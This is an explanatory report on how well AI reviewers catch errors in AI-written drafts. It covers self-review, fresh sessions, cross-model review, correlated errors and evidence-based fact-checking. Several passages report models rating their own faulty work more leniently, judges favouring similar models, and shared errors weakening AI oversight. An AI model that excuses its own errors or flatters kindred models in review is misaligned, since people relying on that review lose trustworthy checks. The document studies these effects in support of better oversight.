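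A new session does remove a different bias, which comes from reviewing a draft in the conversation where it was written. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write software patches and rate them for correctness, then ran tests to see which patches worked. When models rated patches in a new context, a randomly chosen working patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The inflated ratings went mostly to faulty patches. Simply telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect, so moving the draft to a new context matters more than hiding who wrote it.

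### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested directly whether models have knowledge that they fail to use on their own errors. Take the question "What is 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer 3. In one condition, Tsui put the wrong answer in the model's own turn, as though the model had just written it, and let the model continue. In the other, the same wrong answer was part of the user's message. A model that corrects the user's 3 but leaves its own must know the right answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of corrections that go missing:

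$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

Tsui measured a model's blind spot as the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is in its own turn rather than in the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 40% of those in its own turn has a blind spot of 50%. The errors ranged from mistakes in trivial sums to real mistakes in model-written solutions. Across 14 open models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%.

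Because Tsui planted the errors to make the two conditions match exactly, the 64.5% figure is not the share of their own errors that models miss. In a further test, Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or had it and failed to use it, and the test does not distinguish between the two. This modest result is more relevant to anyone planning to paste a draft into a new session.

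The 14 models also did not include reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Tsui found that reasoning models had a blind spot near zero and sometimes slightly negative, so the 64.5% figure is a poor guide to a current reasoning model. Training data probably explains the difference. A typical training example for an ordinary model contains no "Wait", "However" or similar sign of a change of mind, while the typical example had 30 in one large collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the ordinary models' blind spot by 89.3%. Comparable figures for commercial models are scarce because researchers cannot write in the model's turn with most of them. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui could test this way, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

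In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test but counted only explicit objections, in which the model names the wrong claim and rejects it. They presented a wrong claim from the model's own reasoning as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. With the most effective of these labels, explicit objections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of twelve combinations of model and subject. Reasoning models had less room to improve. One, gpt-oss-20B, already objected in 76.7% of cases, and the best label added 16.7 points, which was not statistically significant with 30 cases.

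Models that raised no objection often still reached the right final answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same in DeepSeek's R1 family, which answered correctly in 55% to 78% of cases on one set of problems while the planted error stayed in the visible reasoning. A correct final answer is enough for a mathematics test, but a reviewer that works out the right refund date without flagging the wrong one doesn't help the customer.

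Chen and colleagues also found that a single instruction to trust an outside claim without checking it removed the benefit of labeling the claim as coming from outside. Without that instruction, the models adopted a wrong outside claim at most 3.3% of the time. A review prompt should therefore not introduce the draft as already verified.

### The fresh-session experiment

Song's March 2026 experiment had four conditions, one of which was fresh-session review. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the same 30 texts three times under each condition, for a total of 360 reviews. Song later excluded 30 of those reviews.

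| Review | What the reviewer saw | Findings per text | Catch rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The text | 4.5 | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | The text and the whole conversation | 5.6 | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with request | The text and the original prompt | 4.3 | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, repeated | The text, the conversation and a first review | 5.5 | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

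The fresh session has the highest F1. It caught slightly fewer errors than a single review in the same session, but it also raised about one fewer false alarm per text. Under both conditions, the reviewer missed an average of 3.6 out of five errors.

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives and that the ranking was the same in every run. Song later rechecked the records and withdrew both claims. The fresh session had come first only in the first run, with an F1 of 37.2%, and then scored 25.0% and 23.7%. In one run of the single same-session review, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output. Removing that run raised the condition's F1 from 24.5% to 27.1%, which closed most of the gap with the fresh session.

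After these changes, only the difference between the fresh session and the repeated review remains statistically significant (p = 0.004, adjusted for the number of comparisons). For the fresh session and the single same-session review, p is 0.26, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. For the fresh session and the reviewer that also saw the original prompt, p is 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

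Even the surviving result has weaknesses. The fresh session and the repeated review tied in the third run. The texts and the same-session reviews were in Korean, but the fresh sessions answered in English. This may have helped the fresh sessions, if the model reasons better in English, or hurt them, since the automated matching compared their findings with Korean descriptions of the errors. Song worked alone and used one model, which also wrote the texts and planted the errors. The surviving records contain no raw model output, and Song describes the remaining runs as "unverified rather than known to be clean".

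The poor result for repeated review fits other evidence. The second pass could see the first review, yet it was less precise than a single review, which suggests that the model added objections without reconsidering the earlier ones. Song also cites a follow-up experiment in which a second round of review increased false alarms by 62%. Asking a model to "check again" in the same conversation may therefore produce a longer but worse list of findings.

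Song's own paper is a small case study. One fresh session found 15 errors in the paper's draft. Another then found ten problems with the references, including seven entries with invented or incorrect author names, which the earlier session had missed. The first public version still credited Tsui with figures showing that the blind spot grows with task difficulty. Song found that these figures were not in Tsui's paper when checking every citation against its source.

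### What a new session changes for a message

The case for a new session is strongest when an organisation wants a second review after the drafter has already checked its own work. If the only review now happens in the drafting session, moving it to a new one may reduce false alarms, but Song's data give no good reason to expect it to catch more errors. Khullar and colleagues' results on code are more favourable to the move, and a new session is easy to try. However, software patches pass or fail tests, and nobody has comparable tests for a sentence about a bereavement fare.

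Starting again without the conversation can also deprive the reviewer of facts in it, a problem the experiments hardly measure. In the AI Village, for example, Opus 4.1 wrote an email about Heifer International that read like ordinary marketing. A reviewer that saw only the email would have had no grounds for objecting. A reviewer given all of the agent's notes would have seen Heifer's refusal, but also another agent's misleading interpretation of it.

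The sensible arrangement is to give the reviewer the original records, here Heifer's actual reply, without the drafter's reasoning. Song's reviewer that saw the original prompt scored poorly, but this doesn't count against the arrangement, because a prompt asking for a tutorial is an instruction, while a charity's letter is evidence about what the charity did. With the letter attached, the reviewer can compare the draft against it instead of relying on memory or plausibility.

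## Does a different model catch what the first one missed?

A new session removes the drafting conversation but doesn't change what the model learned in training. If the model wrongly learned that an airline accepts refund claims after travel, a second session will probably miss the error. A model from another developer may catch it, but may also have learned the same mistake from the same web pages, or learned nothing about the airline. The value of a second model therefore depends on how often the two are wrong about the same claims.

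### What independence means

The errors of two models are independent if one model's acceptance of a false claim makes it no more likely that the other will accept it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how far a pair falls short of this. Let two models judge the same false claims, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares that each wrongly accepts. The correlation between their errors is $\rho$, which is zero when the errors are independent. The probability that both accept a false claim is then

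$$\text{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1 p_2\,(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

FA stands for false agreement. The product $p_1 p_2$ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from correlated errors. If the models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 0.5% of them. If the weaker model also made every error the better one made, both would accept 5%, ten times as many.

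The only false claims that reach an email's reviewer are those the drafter has already accepted, so the useful number is the share of these that the reviewer also accepts, $\text{FA}/p_1$. Suppose the drafter and reviewer each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would approve 20% of the drafter's errors, but at a correlation of 0.36 it would approve 49%. A less similar reviewer with the same accuracy and a correlation of 0.26 would approve 41%. A reviewer that accepted only 10% of false claims, with the correlation still at 0.36, would approve 32%. In this example, the more accurate reviewer helps more than the less similar one.

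Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations in 15 open models from five families. The correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted barely differed, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. A second method gave 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixed pairs did slightly worse by that method. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, which makes the choice of models far more important than whether they belong to the same family.

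These figures come from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. In a matched comparison, the rate of false agreement was 13.3% for written answers and 9.1% for probes. Neither model had written the claims, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text the other wrote.

The same paper also proposes a test for shared errors that does not require knowing the truth. A firm could ask both models whether its returns window is longer than 60 days and, separately, whether it is 60 days or shorter. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. Corrected for the models' general tendency to say yes, the test revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset. It can't reveal the rest, because two models that consistently give the wrong window never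 contradict themselves.

### Why different developers' models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a public leaderboard with results for 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for random choice. Random choice is a low baseline because question writers try to include tempting wrong options, but a plausible wrong refund period in a letter is tempting in much the same way.

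Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even across developers. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more agreement, a larger effect than sharing a developer. The effect of accuracy was much smaller on Hugging Face. Models from different companies can also behave almost identically. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

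High accuracy complicates such comparisons, because two very good models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce. They start from an older measure:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, they are halfway from 82% to 100%, so $k$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also treats two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

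Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study shows only an association. It also measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how similar two models' errors are in ordinary prose.

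Newer models show the same pattern. Across 15 models and a mix of benchmarks, Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that errors correlated at 0.53 on average between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. On a harder benchmark, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. In a larger group, all 67 models, from 21 developers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Based on the correlations between pairs, the expected share was about 2.3%, so pairwise comparisons can understate how often a whole group fails together.

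Adding reviewers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine model judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. In just over half of these shared mistakes, the judges reported a contradiction that was not in the answer key, so models can share false alarms as well as missed errors.

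Overlapping training text is an obvious explanation for shared errors. Models can also fail on the same question because it is hard, or because the answer is in a customer record that none of them was given.

### The case for another model

A different model can avoid one weakness of self-review even if it knows no more than the model that wrote the draft. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, with one model answering questions and another marking each answer correct or incorrect. It measured a reviewer's usefulness as the accuracy of the answers the reviewer accepted minus the accuracy of all the answers. If the answering model is right 70% of the time and 80% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 10 points.

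Gains were smallest when models reviewed themselves, slightly larger when they reviewed other models in the same family, and largest when they reviewed models from other families. The more similar two models' answers were, the more wrong answers the reviewer accepted. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

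Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain little from self-review because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. The same model has already missed the remaining errors once, which would explain why another check finds so few.

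Two details weaken the case for cross-family review of emails. Gains were larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Lu and colleagues also counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, though both come from Alibaba. Their results can be consistent with Gorbett and colleagues', because a reviewer from another family may avoid leniency towards familiar reasoning but know few facts that the drafter doesn't. Such a reviewer would help more with a badly reasoned recommendation than with an invented order number.

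### The cross-model experiment

Song's October 2026 experiment is the most direct comparison between a different model and a fresh session of the drafter. It covers ten review conditions and 900 sessions. Song reused the 30 texts with 150 planted errors and 360 earlier reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had written the texts. The other 540 reviews came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and lighter model. Each of these models reviewed every text three times with the original request and three times without it.

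| Reviewer | Saw the request | Catch rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | No | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |

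GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, but its lead over the fresh Claude session was not statistically significant (p = 1.00 after Song adjusted for the number of comparisons). Thirty texts are too few to rule out a useful difference between the two. The table leaves out 14 calls that crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output. Counting them as reviews with no findings lowers GPT-5.4's top score to 30.9%.

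The averages combine types of text on which results differed widely. On documents, which were technical tutorials, GPT-5.4 with the request scored 42.1% and the fresh Claude session 24.5%. All six cross-model conditions scored at least 30.1% on documents, while none of the four same-model conditions scored above 24.5%. On code, the fresh Claude session did better than GPT-5.4 with the request, scoring 40.7% against 37.2%. An organisation that sends mostly prose can't assume from the document results that another developer's model will do better, because results on the presentation scripts, which were also prose, were mixed. On those, GPT-5.4 scored 15.4% with the request and 25.8% without it, against 20.7% for the fresh session. Each category had only ten texts, and Song did not test these differences for significance.

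With the request, GPT-5.4 caught 58% of the planted factual errors, against 48% for the fresh Claude session, and 53% of the internal contradictions, against 37%. For omissions, such as the missing deadline in Anna's tax advice, the figures were almost the same, 21% and 19%.

Song can't attribute GPT-5.4's results to its being a different model, because it was also from a newer generation than the Gemini models and may be a better reviewer than Claude Opus 4.6. The models also ran in different software with different background instructions. GPT-5.4's software could read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory that was, but none of GPT-5.4's findings mentioned the answer files. As in the earlier comparison, Claude may also have lost some matches because many of its fresh-session reviews were in English while the error descriptions were in Korean.

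### Adding two reviewers together

Two reviewers with similar scores can still be worth combining if they find different errors. Song compared the first run of the fresh Claude session with the first run of GPT-5.4 without the request, so both had seen only the texts. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common:

$$56 + 64 - 35 = 85$$

Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). If their findings had been independent, GPT-5.4 would have found about 24 of the 56 errors that Claude caught, matching its 42.7% rate across all 150, and the pair would have found $56 + 64 - 24 = 96$. Instead, GPT-5.4 found 35 of the 56 errors that Claude caught (62.5%) but only 29 of the 94 that Claude missed (31%). It was therefore about half as likely to find the errors that Claude missed, which are the ones the firm would add a second reviewer to catch.

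That 31% is still much better than what a second Claude session added. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64 errors, only 8 more than the better one found alone. The 14-point difference between the mixed pair and the Claude pair was statistically significant (p = 0.006 after adjustment). However, the Claude runs varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the best run could only be paired with a much weaker one. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%.

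Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as one from GPT-5.4 and one from Claude. On the 29 texts with complete results, the GPT-5.4 pair found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude sessions may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the number of errors found from 85 to 87.

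A firm might hope to use the overlap to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, known as capture-recapture, gives an estimate of the total errors in Song's texts:

$$N \approx \frac{56 \times 64}{35} \approx 102$$

With 85 errors found, the firm would expect about 17 others, but there were 65. The method assumes that GPT-5.4 is as likely to catch an error Claude missed as one Claude found. That assumption fails when both reviewers find the same easy errors.

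An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 150 errors, and two reviewers each catch 70% of the 75 easy ones and 10% of the 75 hard ones, working completely independently within each group. Each finds 60 errors, about 37 of which both find, so capture-recapture estimates a total of about 96 instead of 150. These numbers are close to Song's, even though the example doesn't assume shared training. Two reviewers who largely agree may therefore have found only the easy errors.

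### News articles

Song also ran a small test on news claims, which are closer to the contents of a letter than Python functions are. The test used 12 articles that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already assessed, with 43 errors taken from its analyses. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a fresh Claude session each reviewed every article three times. Their F1 scores were 24.4%, 23.8% and 20.7%.

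With three reviews per article each, GPT-5.4 found 33 of the 43 errors and Claude found 24. Both models found 20 of the same errors, slightly more than the 18 expected from independent reviewers, and together they found 37, or 86%. That is more encouraging than the result on the planted errors, but it took six reviews per article, and 12 articles are a small sample. Precision was between 12.7% and 15.5%, so more than five out of six findings matched none of the errors PolitiFact listed. Some of those findings may have been valid objections, but an employee would still have had to read all of them.

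### Stricter reviewers and better reviewers

A different model can raise the catch rate simply by objecting more often. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) shows this with code, using ten recent models that include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model reviewed 109 faulty programs by each of the ten models, itself included, and a correct version of each program by the same model, for a total of 21,800 reviews. Reviewers did not know which model had written the code, and they could write and run their own tests. The models had submitted the faulty programs as finished work, so the errors resemble those left in a completed draft.

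None of the ten models was a reliable reviewer. Seven, including all four Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the faulty programs. The other three, all GPT models, caught more faulty programs but also rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected the faulty version and accepted the correct one in 18.8% of pairs.

The GPT models treated their own work very differently from everyone else's:

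| Three GPT reviewers | Own code | Other models' code |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs rejected | 18–32% | 48–63% |
| Correct programs rejected | 14–34% | 45–61% |

Switching to a different model as reviewer doubled the catch rate for faulty programs, but the share of correct programs rejected rose by almost as much, so these reviewers were hardly better at telling good code from bad. They were just as strict with programs by other GPT models, which suggests that the developer had little effect on their strictness. The results for Claude Opus 5.5 are more hopeful. It accepted 91% of its own faulty programs but 75% of other models', and rejected only 7.8% of correct programs overall.

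Song found a similar pattern when reanalysing an older public set of error-detection results. Pairing a model with Claude 3 Opus, instead of having the model review twice, changed the overall catch rate by half a percentage point, which was not significant. The pairing caught more errors in GPT-4's answers and fewer in those of Llama 2, an older Meta model, and false alarms rose and fell with the catch rate.

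Gaps in a reviewer's training data also cause false alarms. In the main cross-model experiment, Song classified 187 of 1,995 false alarms (9.4%) as products of the reviewer's training. Of these, 136 were claims that a real feature or tool did not exist. Song sorted the findings by keyword and didn't validate the results, so the share is approximate. If a company announces a product that went on sale last month, a reviewer with older training data could likewise report that the product doesn't exist. A person who trusted that finding could then delete the most important sentence in the announcement.

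### Weak and strong reviewers

A small model costs less to use as a second reviewer, but in Song's experiment Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own text in the drafting session. Flash had an F1 of 24.0% when it saw the request and 27.0% when it didn't, compared with 27.1% for Claude. It had the highest precision of any reviewer because it raised fewer objections, but it caught only 20% to 24% of the errors. GPT-5.4 outscored Flash by 8.3 points when both saw the request, a larger difference than any between the same-model conditions. That difference would not remain significant after adjustment for the other comparisons.

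Kim and colleagues help explain why a weak reviewer struggles. They used a model's own answers as the standard for judging other models. The judge gave credit for a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of weaker models. It also marked down better models for correctly answering questions it had got wrong. Likewise, a small model reviewing a strong drafter will sometimes object to a correct statement because it doesn't know the fact.

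Stronger reviewers have the opposite drawback, since their errors tend to resemble a strong drafter's. The formula for false agreement suggests that their extra accuracy usually outweighs this. In the earlier example, halving the reviewer's error rate helped more than lowering the correlation by 0.1. Lu and colleagues also found that stronger models were more useful for reviewing answers from other model families.

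General ability is an unreliable guide to reviewing ability. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, GPT-6 Astra ranked third of ten models at writing code but was barely better than chance as a reviewer. A firm choosing between models would learn more by testing each one on the firm's own past messages, some with known errors and some without. The test needs correct messages because the strictest model would always look best without them.

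### Microsoft's Critique

Microsoft has added a cross-model review feature called Critique to Researcher, an agent in its Copilot assistant that writes reports from web pages and a company's own documents. OpenAI's GPT drafts a report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it before the user sees it, according to Microsoft's support page. Claude checks whether the sources are reliable, whether the report is complete, and whether citations support its key claims. It then produces an improved version of the whole report.

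Microsoft's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), compares Critique with the single-model version of Researcher on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks in ten fields, drawn from anonymised real use. Researchers at the AI search company Perplexity and in academia created the benchmark. Microsoft ran each task five times and had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, score the reports against each task's criteria. Critique scored significantly higher, in the statistical sense, on factual accuracy (by 2.58 points), breadth and depth of analysis (3.33) and presentation (3.04).

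The gain in factual accuracy is evidence that the combined system writes better reports, but it doesn't show how many errors Claude caught. A reviewer that rewrites a report can also add facts, find better sources and reorganise the argument. If the criteria reward a report for including certain facts, adding them raises the accuracy score even if every false sentence in the draft remains. The rewrite can also introduce new errors, which would be only partly visible in the overall score. To measure how well Claude catches errors, Microsoft would need to list the false claims in each draft and count how many Claude removed, how many it missed, and how many correct claims it changed.

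Using a model as judge adds further uncertainty. The judge, GPT-5.2, comes from the same developer as the drafter. If it gives higher scores to text from similar models, as Goel and colleagues' results suggest, the benchmark may understate Claude's contribution. But Goel and colleagues also cite evidence that model judges give higher scores to wordy answers, which could inflate the score of a fuller, more polished report. The written criteria for each task should limit both effects but may not remove them.

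Critique also does more work on each report than the single-model version does. Microsoft does not report results for a second pass by GPT, so some or all of the gain could come from having a second pass at all rather than from using a different model. *Dual‑Model Researcher* (Berry, 2026), an analyst report for the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, concludes that using several models may make first drafts more reliable but that expert review and source checks remain essential.

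GitHub, which Microsoft owns, offers programmers a similar feature in which the reviewer leaves the rewriting to the drafter. When Claude is writing code, GPT-5.4 can review its plans and programs and return a short list of concerns. On a benchmark of difficult programming problems, this closed 74.7% of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model working alone. The concerns included a loop that overwrote its own results, which dropped three of four search categories without an error message. GitHub reports no test with a second Claude session as the reviewer, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from using a different model.

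## Checking claims against evidence

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes an AI-drafted outreach message that credited an attorney with an appeal-court decision. The attorney had written about the case but never argued it. The sentence read naturally, and the message went out unchecked. A reviewer could have caught the error by checking the lawyers' names in the court's record. An evidence check gives the reviewer a record like this for each claim that matters.

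### The steps of an evidence check

Suppose a shop's draft reads, "We received your return on 3 March and have refunded £84, which will reach you within five working days." The reviewer first splits this into claims about the date of the return, the amount of the refund and how long the money will take to arrive. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "have refunded £84" becomes "the shop has refunded this customer £84 for this return".

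Splitting a text into parts before checking it can cause errors, but it helps with longer texts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a checking tool that extracted bare song titles from a singer's biography and labelled them as supported, although a title alone is not a claim. Hobbs and Hinson's checker caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries of news articles, while one of its component models, which judged each summary as a whole, caught 21. The full checker was right about 15 summaries that the component model got wrong, eight of them because it read one sentence at a time and so isolated a single wrong detail.

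The reviewer then chooses which claims to check. An apology needs no source, but an amount, a date, a promise or a statement about someone else usually does. A model's confidence is a poor basis for this choice. *EAVer* (2026), a checker for long answers, has a model rate its confidence in each claim and lets the model skip the search when it is confident about a whole group of related claims. This saves searches, but the factual errors the model is confident about are the most likely to go unchecked.

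For each chosen claim, the reviewer looks for the record closest to the event. Here that means the warehouse log for the return, the payment system for the refund and the current policy for the five days. An earlier email that mentions £84 is weaker evidence, because the drafter may have copied a wrong number from it.

The reviewer doesn't need every document the company has. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested model reviewers on AI-written answers in which people had marked the errors. With only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, a reviewer caught 90.8% of the errors, against 92.7% with the whole source, though it raised more false alarms. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents lowered the catch rate by 2 to 5 points. Replacing it with a wrong document did more harm, raising false alarms to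 20.9 per correct answer, compared with 12.4 with no document and 7.5 with the right one.

Next, the reviewer marks each claim as supported if the record confirms it, contradicted if the record conflicts with it, or not found if the reviewer finds nothing either way. Some checkers, including EAVer, combine the last two as "unsupported", which can make a text look much less accurate than it is. *LLMpedia* (2026) checked encyclopedia articles written from a language model's own knowledge against Wikipedia. It found 86.0% of the claims true, 0.8% false and 13.3% unverifiable, so a checker with only two verdicts would have rejected about 14% of the claims, most of them because they were unverifiable.

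Finally, the reviewer reports each finding with the passage behind it, such as the line in the payment system that shows a £48 refund. An employee can then decide whether the finding is right without repeating the search. Requiring a citation can also reduce false alarms, which fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer when Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and made the reviewer cite one for each complaint.

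### From self-questioning to search

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early version of this procedure in which one model does every step. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its facts, answers them, and revises the draft where those answers contradict it. For the shop's email, the model would ask how much the shop had refunded and have to answer without seeing the payment system. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a model relying on its own knowledge in this way may confirm its own wrong answers.

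The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) checks facts with Google searches instead of relying on the model's memory. It splits a long answer into individual facts, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, searches for it, and determines whether the results support it. Google DeepMind researchers introduced SAFE in 2024 to score models on a benchmark, but the same steps work on a draft.

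More recent systems use methods from human fact-checkers. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives AI agents written guidance based on these methods, including a four-level ranking of sources, rules for handling denials, and a required search for counter-evidence. The guidance also covers cherry-picking and omitted context, which can be easy to miss when each fact is checked separately.

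### The accuracy of automated fact-checkers

Deciding whether a given document supports a claim is the easier task. Drafts need this check even when the drafter had the document in its prompt. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara, which measures how often models add unsupported statements when they summarise a text. The rate was between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models.

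The public benchmark LLM-AggreFact tests checkers on 29,320 human-labeled claims from 11 datasets. It scores them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Guessing scores about 50%. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson's checker scored 79.51%, statistically level with the best published system at 79.45%. They founded the company that sells the checker, but they have released its verdict on every claim so that others can recalculate the score.

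Averaged over the datasets, their checker accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. At those rates, an email with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim would produce an average of 0.77 real findings and 1.6 false alarms, so about one finding in three would be real. Accuracy also varies greatly with the material. The checker scored 90.6% on one dataset and 60.0% on another, where the leading systems did no better.

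Checkers have more trouble when they have to find the evidence themselves. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested systems on four collections of claims, from politics to climate science. Two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate with evidence selected by human annotators than with search results. On social-media claims about climate, the smaller model was 24 points less accurate with search results than with no evidence, and the larger was 19 points less accurate. Part of this drop may come from the dataset, where a claim's wording is a strong clue to its label. Both models are old, but a leading commercial model also did worse with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone.

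Models have scored very highly when checking some medical claims. Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, gave two models 20 statements to check, mostly about drugs. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with three pharmacists on all 20, and OpenBioLLM-70B, a specialised medical model, agreed on 19. The statements were short and self-contained, such as whether sumatriptan treats dizziness, and the answers are in standard reference works, so they were easier to check than most claims about a particular patient.

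### The Stanford study of replies to patients

The most direct evidence on messages comes from Stanford Health Care, where a language model drafts replies to patients' online portal messages. Clinicians can use, edit or discard the drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an automated reviewer did better when it could see how clinicians had answered similar messages.

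The reviewer always saw the patient's message, the draft, and parts of the patient's record, such as the last note and the earlier conversation. In one condition, it also saw up to five past patient messages with the clinicians' replies. Software selected these exchanges from an archive of about 147,000, first by physician, department and specialty, then by similarity to the new message. The reviewer decided whether the draft contained an error and, if so, assigned one or more of 59 specific error codes. A physician labelled 100 of the drafts with the same codes.

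| Specific errors in 100 drafts | Without past exchanges | With past exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors found | 30 of 102 | 59 of 102 |
| False alarms | 102 | 75 |
| Catch rate | 29.4% | 57.8% |
| Precision | 22.7% | 44.0% |
| F1 | 25.6% | 50.0% |

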